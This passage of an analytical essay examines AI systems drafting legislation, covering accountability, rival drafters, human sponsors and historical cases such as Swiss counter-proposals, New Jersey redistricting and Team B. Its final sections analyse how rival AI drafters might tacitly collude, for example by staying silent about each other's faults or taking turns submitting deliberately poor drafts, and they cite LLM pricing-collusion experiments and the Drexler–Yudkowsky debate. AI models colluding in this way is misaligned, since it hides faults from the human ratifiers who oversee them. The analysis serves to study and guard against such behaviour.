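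A legislature could try to give AI drafters a reputation by keeping a public register of their clauses and how courts later read them. The register would help people choose between systems, but it would improve the drafting only if the system, or whoever trains it, responded to the entries. A developer could also train a model to win drafting contests, and losing would then matter to the model in the sense the theorems assume. But this training would reward pleasing the ratifier on the day of the vote, and no developer can train today's model on how a clause will work in 2040.

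The usual reply is that the developer can suffer even if the system cannot. Ratifiers can stop using a system that drafts badly, which costs its developer revenue, and the law could make the developer liable for any harm the drafts cause.

However, the developer's interests only partly match the ratifier's. A developer wants to satisfy its customer, and in Porto Alegre the customer was Rosário, who wanted a bill that would pass. The council was not a customer, so it could not pressure the developer by cancelling a subscription. The mismatch would shrink if the ratifier hired the rival systems itself, though the ratifier would still be only one of each developer's customers.

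The penalty may also come too late. Suppose a developer would lose $1 million if a court blamed it for a bad clause, but the dispute takes 15 years to reach court and the chance of blame is then one in five. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the expected penalty is worth about $48,000 today. Losing next year's business is a quicker penalty, so the reply works better for a legislature that passes dozens of bills a year than for a constitution, where there may be no next contract. Human drafters of constitutions are in a somewhat similar position because their commission usually disbands, but they generally have to live under the text, among people who remember who wrote it.

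### How penalties change drafting

Contract law has long held drafters responsible for unclear wording. Under a rule called *contra proferentem*, a court reads an ambiguous term against the party that supplied it. Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* lists sources for the rule from the French Civil Code of 1804 to modern principles of international commerce. *Contract Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review comment on an insurance dispute, gives one rationale, treating the rule as a penalty that puts the cost of ambiguity on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

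If the Porto Alegre water department had written the negligence exception into a contract, an owner who left a gate unlocked could argue that "adequate" security did not require a lock. If the word was truly ambiguous, the court would rule against the department as the drafter, so the department would have had a reason to define "adequate" before anyone complained. This rule gives the drafter itself a reason to look for ambiguities, whereas a rival drafter helps only if it notices them.

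Legal scholars disagree about how well the rule works. Horton (2009), in *Flipping the Script*, argues that strictly applying the rule offsets firms' strong incentives to use ambiguity strategically in standard contracts. Boardman (2006), in *Contra Proferentem*, is more pessimistic, because insurers have kept some clauses for decades while courts repeatedly called them ambiguous and ruled against the insurer. She argues that once courts have settled what a clause means, the insurer can predict its costs, and that this certainty is often worth more than a favourable meaning. Policyholders seldom read the wording, so insurers write it for judges. She makes an exception for clauses that an insurer could not afford to have read against it.

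Liability for AI developers would probably have similarly mixed effects. Developers would treat a small, predictable penalty as a business expense. They might also steer their models towards wording that courts had already interpreted, whether or not it suited the new law. They would pay more attention to a very large penalty, but some might refuse to let their models draft laws at all. Developers might also try to contract out of liability, as parties to a contract can exclude *contra proferentem*. Trans-Lex includes a standard clause for doing so.

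### Selection instead of sanctions

You can get good work by choosing the right people as well as by penalizing bad work. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012, first published in 1999) distinguishes between sanctioning politicians for poor performance and selecting good ones. Fearon thought selection was the more plausible account of elections when voters can barely judge what politicians do but can somewhat tell good candidates from bad. By the same reasoning, a ratifier does not need to threaten an AI drafter with penalties if it can find one that drafts faithfully anyway.

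Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study both effects in one model. In each period, a voter looks at the incumbent's record and keeps or replaces him, and whoever is in office then secretly works or shirks. Good politicians always work. Opportunists gain 1 from each period in office if they shirk and 1 − κ if they work, where κ is between 0 and 1. They value a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ is also between 0 and 1.

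Given these payoffs, the threat of removal can make an opportunist work only if δ is at least κ. Even if voters caught and removed every shirker, which they cannot do in the model, an opportunist would get an average of 1 − κ per period by always working and the equivalent of 1 − δ by shirking. An AI drafter that is almost indifferent to its future use has a δ close to zero, so the threat of replacement has almost no effect on it.

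The model's main result is encouraging for the ratifier, since weak sanctions need not prevent selection in the long run and may even guarantee it. If no equilibrium keeps opportunists working in every period, then in every equilibrium the voters eventually settle on a good politician and keep him. Where constant discipline is possible, there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking.

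Replacing bad drafters until a good one appears can take too long. If one drafter in ten is good and the ratifier can tell whether each is good after a single text, it will go through nine bad drafters on average before it finds a good one. A city might tolerate that for minor by-laws, but a country adopting a constitution cannot. The result also depends on politicians' characters never changing, whereas a developer can update a model overnight.

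A ratifier could do some of the selecting in advance by testing the systems on old bills whose effects are known. But the tests would mostly reveal the kinds of faults that old bills had, and a model may have learned in training how those bills turned out.

### Who can say what a clause meant

An AI-written clause also leaves later readers without an author to consult. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) discusses the Porto Alegre law as an example. Someone who prompts a chatbot for a bill intends to make law and to achieve a certain result. But nobody intended anything by the particular words, so a court cannot settle a dispute about "adequate" by asking what the author actually meant.

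Rabanos and Spaić do not think this prevents the text from being law. They imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules and lives by it, then learns that cats jumping on typewriters produced the words and a person merely picked out the sensible passages. A tribesman says they have no law, and Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong. On their view, people make a text law by using it as law, and judges give it meaning by choosing among possible readings, as they do with statutes written by people. They draw on the legal theorist Francesca Poggi, who argues that a legislature intends to approve a text but has no shared intention about what the text means.

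This persuasively answers whether AI-written text can be law, but it is less helpful to a ratifier. If judges supply the meaning afterwards, the ratifier does not fully know what it is approving. Rabanos and Spaić concede that the content of such laws might seem "indeterminate to an unbearable degree". The judges may also have help from AI, since *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reports that some US federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions.

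Rival drafters could partly substitute for an accountable human drafter. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes debates among AI agents over constitutional proposals, which produced a list of articles that need human arbitration. It suggests holding a series of debates that build on one another, much like *travaux préparatoires*, the preparatory papers behind a law or treaty. A later court could use such a record to see which readings a rival had raised and how the drafter had replied, and the ratifier could adopt those replies as the official explanation. However, the record would cover only the questions that someone asked, so it would help the clerk with the unlocked gate only if a rival had asked about gates.

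### Faults that no rival gains by exposing

A self-interested rival points out a fault when it gains by doing so. If both drafts have the same fault, exposing it may not change which draft wins, so neither drafter has much reason to mention it.

Rivals can also stay silent even when only one text has a fault. In the earlier two-text example, drafter 2 exposed the fault in text B because it stood to gain 0.25. Suppose instead that both drafters value B at 0.65 and A at 0.60, while the ratifier still values B at 0.50 and A at 0.60. Both drafters would keep quiet, and the ratifier, seeing them agree that B is fine, would unknowingly lose 0.10. This is consistent with the theorem, because ε is 0.075 for these values and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.15.

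Laws about AI are an obvious place for this to happen, because every developer might benefit from a weak liability clause. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns of a circular process in which AI systems shape the law that governs them. One response it considers is to limit AI's role in lawmaking and keep consequential decisions with humans.

Agents may also leave out important facts when they have no motive to hide them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups using its Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 trials, and groups using other models in 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Rivals might speak up more readily than these cooperating agents did, but the result is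 a reason not to assume that a debate will bring out everything the participants know.

### A human who signs

A middle position keeps the rival drafts and adds a named human sponsor, who edits the chosen text, signs it and answers for it afterwards. A 2023 Massachusetts bill is a simple example of such sponsorship. State senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help write the bill, which would regulate systems like ChatGPT. The published text discloses this and attributes any errors to the bill's "human authors" instead of the language model. Rosário also signed his bill, but without disclosing ChatGPT's role in it.

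Pope Leo XIV made a related argument to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He said that giving AI systems legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm facing a "faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he also wanted people to be able to challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. In August, he had told Catholic legislators that AI requires "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*).

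His worry about personhood is reasonable, though companies are legal persons too and people can sue them. Personhood would do the most damage if the AI system owned nothing and its legal status shielded the people behind it. Someone harmed by an AI-written clause could then sue the system but would get no compensation. Naming a chatbot as the author of a law, with no human sponsor, would create a political version of the same problem.

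A sponsor restores much of the accountability that competition leaves out, because the council can summon the sponsor and voters can remove them. A sponsor who has decided what each clause is for can also explain it later. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law gets its legitimacy from the political community that authors it, and describes a scheme in which the public would adopt the rules that bind AI models and publish them with reasons. A sponsor's signed explanation of each clause could supply such reasons for a law that AI systems drafted.

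All this depends on the sponsor understanding the text. Rosário did not notice that his bill's justification broke off mid-sentence. A sponsor who cannot follow a draft can still take the blame for it, but the prospect of blame no longer improves the draft, because the sponsor cannot tell which clauses to worry about. Rival AI critics could point out the doubtful clauses, but if the sponsor then depends on the critics to explain them, the council is in effect questioning the AI systems through the sponsor.

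The council could check the sponsor's understanding by questioning them without a chatbot and striking any clause they could not explain. That would slow lawmaking and lose some of the benefit of AI drafting, since it would limit laws to what a person can follow. A 1,484-page defence bill would need many sponsors, each responsible for a part, and it would be hard to find anyone who could answer for how the parts interact.

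## What rivalry achieves in human institutions

Legislatures have oppositions, courts have opposing lawyers, and governments sometimes give two agencies the same job. Supporters of rival drafting can cite these arrangements as evidence that rivals check each other. Opponents can reply that human rivals nearly always answer to someone, such as voters, a court or a professional body, and that rivalry might achieve little without that accountability.

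The table sets out four cases in which rivals put competing texts or arguments to someone else for a decision.

| Case | Who drafts or argues | What a rival gains by exposing the other | Who chooses | To whom the rivals answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss initiatives | A citizens' committee and parliament | Votes for its own text or for the status quo | Voters and cantons | Parliament answers to voters, the committee to nobody in particular |
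| New Jersey districts | Delegations from the two main parties | A map that wins it more seats | A neutral member, if the parties disagree | Party leaders, with courts reviewing the map |
| Trials | A lawyer for each side | A favourable verdict | A judge or jury | Clients, the court and the profession |
| Team B | US intelligence agencies and an outside panel | Influence over the official estimate | The director of central intelligence | The agencies answer to the government, the panel to hardly anyone |

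### Swiss initiatives and counter-proposals

In Switzerland, a committee of citizens can write a constitutional amendment and force a national vote on it by collecting 100,000 valid signatures within 18 months, according to *Popular initiative* on the official guide ch.ch. Parliament cannot alter the text, but it can put a rival amendment, called a direct counter-proposal, on the same ballot. International IDEA's *Which institutions can propose an alternative to proposals contained in a citizens' initiative?* explains that parliament usually does this when it thinks the issue is important but the initiative is too radical. The counter-proposal tends to fall somewhere between the initiative and the status quo.

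Voters then answer three questions, set out in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976): whether they prefer the initiative to the current law, whether they prefer the counter-proposal to the current law, and which should take effect if both pass. To pass, an amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, Switzerland's states. International IDEA's *What happens when there is a valid alternative proposal?* reproduces the constitutional rule for cases where voters and cantons disagree on the third question. Officials add each text's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantonal vote, and the text with the higher total takes effect. An initiative with 52 percent of the voters but only 40 percent of the cantons would therefore lose to the counter-proposal by 92 to 108.

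Until 1987, voters could not approve both texts. If 60 percent wanted some change but split 35 to 25 between the two versions, both failed. A parliament that wanted no change could therefore benefit from offering a counter-proposal.

Swiss voters used the procedure on 28 November 2010 to decide when foreigners should be deported for crimes. An initiative by the right-wing Swiss People's Party called for deporting foreigners convicted of any offence on a list that included both murder and benefit fraud. Parliament's counter-proposal tied deportation more closely to the seriousness of the crime and required respect for international law. It drew attention to the initiative's main weakness, that it might treat minor offenders too harshly. The initiative still passed, with 52.9 percent of the vote. The counter-proposal failed with 45.8 percent, so the tie-breaking question did not matter.

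The argument continued for years. In 2012, before parliament had passed a law to carry out the amendment, the party launched a second initiative to enforce a strict version. Parliament's 2015 law let judges make exceptions for hardship. The second initiative still went to a vote in February 2016, and 58.9 percent of voters rejected it. Both drafters could still argue about what the amendment meant, and voters could settle the matter.

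Le News' *Swiss votes, initiatives and referenda* (2025) counts 236 votes on Swiss initiatives, of which only 11 percent succeeded. But the legal scholar Gabriela Rohner studied initiatives from 1891 to 2010 and found that more than half of those that reached a vote led to a change in the law. Swissinfo's *Every three months, a revolution* reports that these changes came more often through a counter-proposal than through the initiative itself.

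Counter-proposals can lose when both texts are on the ballot, as they did in 2000, 2002 and 2010. They have often done better after the initiative's committee withdrew its own text, as with the amendments on family doctors in 2014 (88 percent of the vote) and cycle paths in 2018 (74 percent). Much of the benefit of rivalry therefore comes before the vote, when the threat of an initiative pushes parliament to offer something and the committee decides whether to accept it.

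Like an AI drafter, the members of a Swiss initiative committee hold no office that voters can take away. Switzerland has had such drafters for more than a century. However, the main critic of a committee's text is an elected parliament, which must pass laws to carry out whatever voters approve. Voters can also reject the text and keep a status quo that most of them find tolerable. These are favourable conditions for an unaccountable drafter, and a country without a working constitution would lack them.

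### New Jersey's rival maps

New Jersey redraws its 40 state legislative districts every ten years. The leaders of the two main parties each appoint five members to an Apportionment Commission, and the chief justice adds a neutral eleventh member if the parties cannot agree. Philip Carchman, a retired judge, was the eleventh member in 2021–22. His *Legislative Apportionment in New Jersey 2022* (2024) describes how the system has worked since the state created it in 1966.

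The neutral member's vote gives each party a reason to moderate its demands. Suppose the neutral member thinks a fair map would give the Democrats about 23 districts. If the Democratic map gives the Democrats 27 and the Republican map gives them 21, the Republican map wins because it is closer. A Democratic map with 24 would have beaten it. Each party also benefits from pointing out where the other's map is unfair.

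The neutral member chose the Democratic map in 1981, 2001 and 2011 and the Republican one in 1991. In 1981 that member was the political scientist Donald Stokes, who had only a month to do the job. He later wrote that the parties broadly agreed on the final map but split five to five for political reasons.

Carchman started in October 2021, about four months before the commission adopted a map. He published nine standards, including equal population, fair treatment of minority voters and fairness between the parties. He told the delegations he wanted them to agree or, failing that, to produce maps so close that he would find it hard to choose. They pressed him to reveal how his experts would score the maps, which would have helped them draw maps that scored well, but an agreement made the issue moot. The commission passed a compromise map by 9 votes to 2, with one dissenter from each party,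 according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey redistricting*.

The parties wanted different maps, but neither was keen to let the public see drafts. Carchman wanted to publish draft maps for public comment, which no earlier commission had done, and both delegations strongly resisted before they agreed to a release.

The court record is less favorable to rivalry. The parties agreed on maps after the 1966 reform and again in 1971, and New Jersey's courts rejected both. All four maps that a neutral member chose survived legal challenges. Carchman attributes much of the difference to the courts, which had clarified the rules by the time neutral members were choosing maps. Still, the parties had twice approved an unlawful map despite having strong reasons to attack each other. A main problem was that the districts had unequal populations, which hurts voters in the larger districts but need not hurt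 either party.

The neutral member can also go wrong. A separate New Jersey commission draws the state's congressional districts, and in December 2021 its tie-breaker, John Wallace, cast the deciding vote for the Democratic map, which won 7 to 6. He said he chose it because the Republicans had won the previous time. That explanation used nothing from the rival maps or the arguments about them. He gave a better one because a court could ask for it, as the New Jersey Supreme Court did in *Matter of Congressional Districts by New Jersey Redistricting Commission* before dismissing the Republicans' challenge.

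The delegations work hard on their maps because they answer to party leaders who want seats. Answering to those leaders gives them no reason to care about voters who belong to neither party.

### Why courts use advocates

Lawyers in a trial are partisan by design. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why anyone would pay two partisans instead of one impartial investigator. They answered that the partisans can be much easier to motivate.

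Suppose the Porto Alegre council is deciding whether to lengthen or shorten the deadline for replacing stolen meters. There may be evidence for either change. Searching for each kind costs $1,000 of effort and succeeds 30 percent of the time, independently of the other search. If only one search succeeds, the council makes the change that the evidence supports. If neither or both succeed, it leaves the deadline alone. The council cannot see how hard anyone works or fine anyone, and it can base pay only on its decision.

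When the council uses two advocates, it pays each one a bonus if the decision favors that advocate. An advocate wins if it finds evidence and its rival does not, and the probability of this is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A bonus of $4,762 gives each advocate $1,000 on average, just enough to cover the effort. The council expects to pay $2,000 in total.

A single investigator is harder to motivate. A bonus for leaving the deadline alone would reward doing nothing, so the council has to pay for a change in either direction. But an investigator who has found evidence for one side will lose the bonus by finding evidence for the other. One search produces a change with probability 0.30 and two searches with probability 0.42, so the second search adds only 0.12. If that search costs the investigator $1,000, the bonus has to be at least $1,000 ÷ 0.12, or $8,333, to make it worthwhile. At that bonus, the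 council can expect to pay 0.42 × $8,333, or $3,500. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would make the second search worthwhile.

This is a good argument for partisanship, because the council hears both sides without anyone having to be public-spirited. But it holds only if pay is tied to the decision. If the council could pay for each piece of evidence, one investigator would also cost $2,000. The argument may also apply less to AI, since a user can instruct one system to search for both kinds of evidence without offering it a bonus. It applies better to a system that its developer has trained to win, because that system could learn to stop searching once it had a winning argument.

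Advocates in the model can hide evidence but cannot make it up. Real lawyers could do both, so courts do not rely on rivalry alone. The US Constitution requires prosecutors to give the defence important evidence that favours the accused, and lawyers can lose their licences for knowingly presenting false evidence. The opposing lawyer often catches a lie, but these rules matter most when the opponent cannot know that hidden evidence exists.

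### Team B

In 1976 a group of critics was allowed to write a rival to one of the most important US intelligence documents, the annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, which the CIA and the other intelligence agencies produced together. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the estimate understated the Soviet threat. George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, agreed to let three outside panels examine the same data. Two panels studied missile accuracy and air defence, and the third, usually called Team B, studied Soviet objectives.

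The historian Richard Pipes, who led the panel, recalls in *Team B* (1986) asking whether it should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. Officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The panel's report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that its members were known for taking a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

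Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war the way Americans did. It argued that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority, believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and would not let economic problems slow its military build-up. It warned that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, concludes in his review *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared, and it dismissed economic limits when Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines,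 it treated that absence as ominous.

Missile accuracy was especially important because only accurate missiles could destroy American missiles in their reinforced silos. In 1974 the agencies thought that half the warheads from the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 metres of their targets. After the 1976 exercise they generally assumed about 400 metres. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to show that the true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the critics were pushing the estimate in the wrong direction. Podvig gives the outside challenge some credit for the lower estimate, while Garthoff attributes later revisions to new evidence, including Soviet missile tests.

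Team B still has defenders. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical faults Team B identified continue to distort US assessments. Team B's complaint about past estimates also had some basis, because the agencies had badly underestimated the number of Soviet missiles for much of the 1960s. But its picture of confident Soviet aggressors does not fit very well with the interviews described in National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The former officials recalled feeling insecure even when they had more long-range missiles than the United States, and many thought the Americans were preparing to strike first.

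The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) supported the idea of outside criticism but not the way Bush and the board had carried it out. It found that the choice of members had predetermined Team B's conclusions. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to debate well-known experts. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, however, thought it reasonable to choose sceptics when the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had failed.

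The committee was more positive about the technical panels, where it saw real give-and-take, but it did not try to judge whose estimates were right. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. The missile figures support his objection, since a polite, expert exchange about accuracy was followed by a less accurate number.

Team B is the closest of the four cases to rivalry without accountability. The panel had at most twelve weeks to write its report, then disbanded. No member was responsible for defending its forecasts as new evidence came in. Pipes joined the National Security Council staff in 1981, two years before it became clear that US estimates of Soviet accuracy had been too high.

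The accountable agencies were inaccurate too. According to Garthoff, even the low end of their forecasts exceeded the number of Soviet warheads in every year from 1978 to 1985. A better design might have included a panel that suspected the agencies of exaggerating. Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that a ratifier learns most from opposing biases, and Team B was biased only toward overstating the Soviet threat.

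### When several agencies do the same job

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlapping agencies, which administrators usually see as wasteful, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He argued that governments can do what engineers do when they make reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding backups, such as a second braking system in a car. If each agency independently misses a serious fault 10 percent of the time, two will both miss it 1 percent of the time, and three will all miss it 0.1 percent of the time.

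These figures assume that the agencies fail independently. US estimates of Soviet missile numbers show what happens when they do not. Several agencies contributed to each estimate, and any of them could record a dissent. In December 1957 the joint estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when the true number was four. Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower and more accurate figures than the CIA in these years, while the Air Force gave much higher ones. A careful reader therefore at least knew that the number was in doubt.

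A few years later the agencies all underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. The 1964 estimate was 400 to 700 by mid-1970. The Air Force, usually the most alarmed, dissented with 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371, so a reader who treated the Air Force figure as the worst case would have been badly misled. Having more agencies did not help because they shared the assumption that a fairly modest force would satisfy Soviet leaders.

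Duplication can also make each agency less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which concerns security at nuclear facilities, Scott Sagan warned that guards may slacken when they know others are on duty. The effect does not have to be very large to cancel the benefit of duplication. If one agency alone catches 90 percent of faults, but each of two agencies catches only 65 percent because it relies on the other, the pair will miss about 12 percent of faults, compared with 10 percent for the single agency.

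Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) assumes that agencies have their own goals. In his model, duplication can help when all the agencies want something different from what their political superior wants. It helps less when even one agency's goals are close to the superior's, because the agencies may then leave the work to each other. Duplication can also be unnecessary if the superior can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. This suggests that rivalry and sanctions can partly substitute for each other, and that a ratifier with no good way to punish an AI drafter has more reason to want several.

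### What carries over to AI drafters

None of these cases shows rivalry working well entirely by itself. Apart from laboratory tests of legislatures with two rival advisers, the best evidence for rivalry is the Swiss initiative, where one drafter is largely unaccountable but its main critic is accountable. In New Jersey and in trials, courts deal with faults that the rivals have no reason to expose. Team B was subject to much weaker outside checks, and its criticism was energetic but mostly wrong.

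The motive to criticise probably carries over best to AI. Human rivals get it from the party or client they represent, and a council could supply something similar by instructing one AI system to argue for property owners and another for tenants. Pipes's panel suggests that this will produce a forceful case whether or not it is sound, so the council should assign critics on both sides. It would also have to decide which interests get a drafter. New Jersey gives delegations to two parties, and everyone else has to rely on the neutral member or a court to protect their interests.

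Professional discipline does not carry over so easily, because a lawyer who invents a precedent risks a career and an AI drafter has no career to risk. A council could still check every citation automatically and disqualify any draft that contains a false one. But this would work only for claims that someone can verify before the vote, and nobody can verify in advance a prediction that a negligence clause will cause few disputes. Similarly, nobody in Washington in 1976 could look up the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Team B did most of its damage with unverifiable claims of this kind. Such claims are often the most important ones in a new law.

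An AI system may not slacken when another system is checking the same bill, but its developer might spend less on testing it, and legislators might read less of the bill themselves. A council that used to have a lawyer read every clause could end up with three AI critics and no person reading the whole bill. It could guard against this by planting a few errors in the drafts and checking whether its staff notice them.

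## Whether rival AI drafters would collude

Rivalry protects a ratifier only as long as the rivals keep criticizing each other's texts, and two drafters may both gain by holding back. Companies sometimes reach such understandings about prices, occasionally without communicating. AI drafters might similarly stop pointing out the faults in each other's texts.

### What collusion would look like in a draft

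If the Porto Alegre council had asked two AI systems for rival bills on stolen meters, both might have left out the same safeguard, such as an owner's right to appeal a finding of negligence. Or each might have left the other's weak clauses unchallenged, with one ignoring the undefined word "adequate" and the other a loophole that lets the department postpone its deadline.

The drafters could also divide the subject between them. One would write careful rules on replacing meters and careless rules on billing, and the other would do the reverse, leaving the council with only one serious proposal on each topic. Over a series of bills, they could take turns winning, with the loser submitting a deliberately poor draft, much as construction firms do when rigging bids for public contracts.

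AI drafters could collude without exchanging messages. In tacit collusion, each party watches what the others do and adjusts, expecting them to do the same. A drafter that criticised its rival mildly last month, and got mild criticism in return, may keep its criticism mild.

The council would see only that the drafts agree, which can happen without collusion. If both drafts omit a right of appeal, an appeal may be pointless, or the drafters may both have overlooked it because they were trained similarly. *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) describes this kind of agreement without coordination between two sellers that rely on the same AI model.

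A ratifier therefore learns very little about collusion from seeing two drafters agree. Suppose it believes that one pair of drafters in five colludes, that colluding drafters always call a clause sound, and that honest pairs agree that it is sound 70 percent of the time. When both drafters call the clause sound, the ratifier should raise its estimate of collusion only from 20 to 26 percent. Open disagreement doesn't rule out collusion either, because colluding drafters could argue at length about trivial clauses.

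### Drexler and Yudkowsky

Drexler bases his optimism about preventing collusion on two lists, one of conditions that make collusion easier and one of conditions that make it harder. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints both lists from an earlier technical report of his. The right-hand column below applies the conditions to drafting.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | In drafting |
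|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Two drafters, or a dozen drafters and critics |
| Schemes that survive a defector | Schemes that fail unless everyone joins | One critic who speaks up can alert the ratifier |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | One developer's systems, or several developers' systems with opposed instructions |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | A shared forum, or separate submissions |
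| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | The same drafters for every bill, or new ones each time |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No shared knowledge of them | Drafters that know who their rivals are, or do not |

Drexler adds that people building such systems would often choose the second set of conditions anyway. They want several proposals to improve quality and varied critics to catch more errors. They also tend to apply a fixed model to one problem after another, so it treats each problem afresh.

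As with Landau's duplicate agencies, adding more participants helps only if they act independently. If ten critics each have an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a fault, they will all stay silent only 11 percent of the time. If the ten are copies that always act alike, that rises to 80 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, disputed this in an online exchange with Drexler. He asked readers to imagine 20 systems far more intelligent than their designers, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He thought it was hubris to expect the designers' arrangements to prevent that cooperation, because each system could model the range of systems it might face and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

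On this view, any two systems can gain from a deal, even if their goals differ, unless those goals are almost exactly opposed. Yudkowsky doubted that current training methods give anyone enough control to build systems with exactly opposed goals. Humans could not join the deal because they cannot predict the systems well enough.

Drexler did not accept this as an argument against his proposal. He claimed that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, and an example of one that would fail does not refute that. He said critics would need something like a theorem with explicit assumptions to dismiss the whole approach. When a commenter suggested that copies of one model might collude, Drexler replied that a designer should often count the copies as a single source, and could also re-run them from a saved state to see how they behave under different questioning.

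The two were partly discussing different systems. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how such systems could stop stronger ones from destroying the world. That question matters much less for drafting, because a critic that reliably finds undefined words would be useful to a city council even if it couldn't help against a superintelligence.

In a discussion of "open agency", an approach to AI safety related to Drexler's, one researcher took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. The researcher was convinced by Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but thought this would take careful design and large groups of systems. In an unconstrained contest between just two systems, the researcher sided with Yudkowsky and expected collusion to become almost certain as they approached superintelligence. The simplest form of rival drafting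 is such a contest, so on this view it should be avoided once the systems are very capable.

### When silence pays

Drexler asked for arguments with explicit assumptions, and economists have a standard one about rivals that meet repeatedly. It can apply to drafting even though only one draft can win, because the council can also reject both, which gives the drafters a shared interest in keeping the council satisfied. The following probabilities are invented for illustration.

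| | Drafter 1 wins | Drafter 2 wins | Council rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposes the other's faults | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Only drafter 1 exposes faults | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Both expose faults | 30% | 30% | 40% |

On a single bill, each drafter does better by exposing its rival, whatever the rival does. This may not hold over many bills. A drafter's chance of winning a bill is C if both stay silent, D if it alone exposes its rival, and N if each exposes the other. As before, δ is how much a drafter values a win on the next bill relative to a win now. Suppose both stay silent until one exposes the other, and then both expose everything on every later bill.

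Permanent silence is worth C/(1 − δ) to each drafter. Speaking up is worth D now and N on every later bill, or D + δN/(1 − δ) in total. Silence is at least as good if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If two drafters value the next bill more than half as much as the present one, they can both keep silent. A drafter that cares only about the present bill has a δ of zero and speaks up.

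*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition for two sellers who can keep their prices high or undercut each other. It also considers a seller who notices a rival's undercutting only with probability ρ, which changes the threshold to (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). If the chance of noticing is one in four, the threshold in the drafting example rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the silence is much harder to sustain.

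Public criticism lets the drafters monitor each other far better than the ratifier can monitor them. If one drafter publishes a list of its rival's faults, the rival sees that it has broken the silence, so ρ is 1. But the ratifier can't easily see a fault that both drafters keep quiet about.

### What AI agents do in pricing games

Most experimental evidence on collusion between AI agents comes from pricing games. In each round, every seller sets a price, and the cheaper sellers attract more customers. At the competitive price, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is higher and gives the sellers the largest combined profit. Keeping prices high is roughly like drafters staying silent about each other's faults, and undercutting is like exposing a rival's fault. The customers are in the ratifier's position.

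In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or telling it that its competitor was an AI system. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and they quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level.

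Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated the point about long-run profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Instructions that mentioned selling more by charging less led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also reset some games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so worry about a price war seems to be one cause of the high prices. The main results held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

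The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). With the instructions that stressed profit, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive level.

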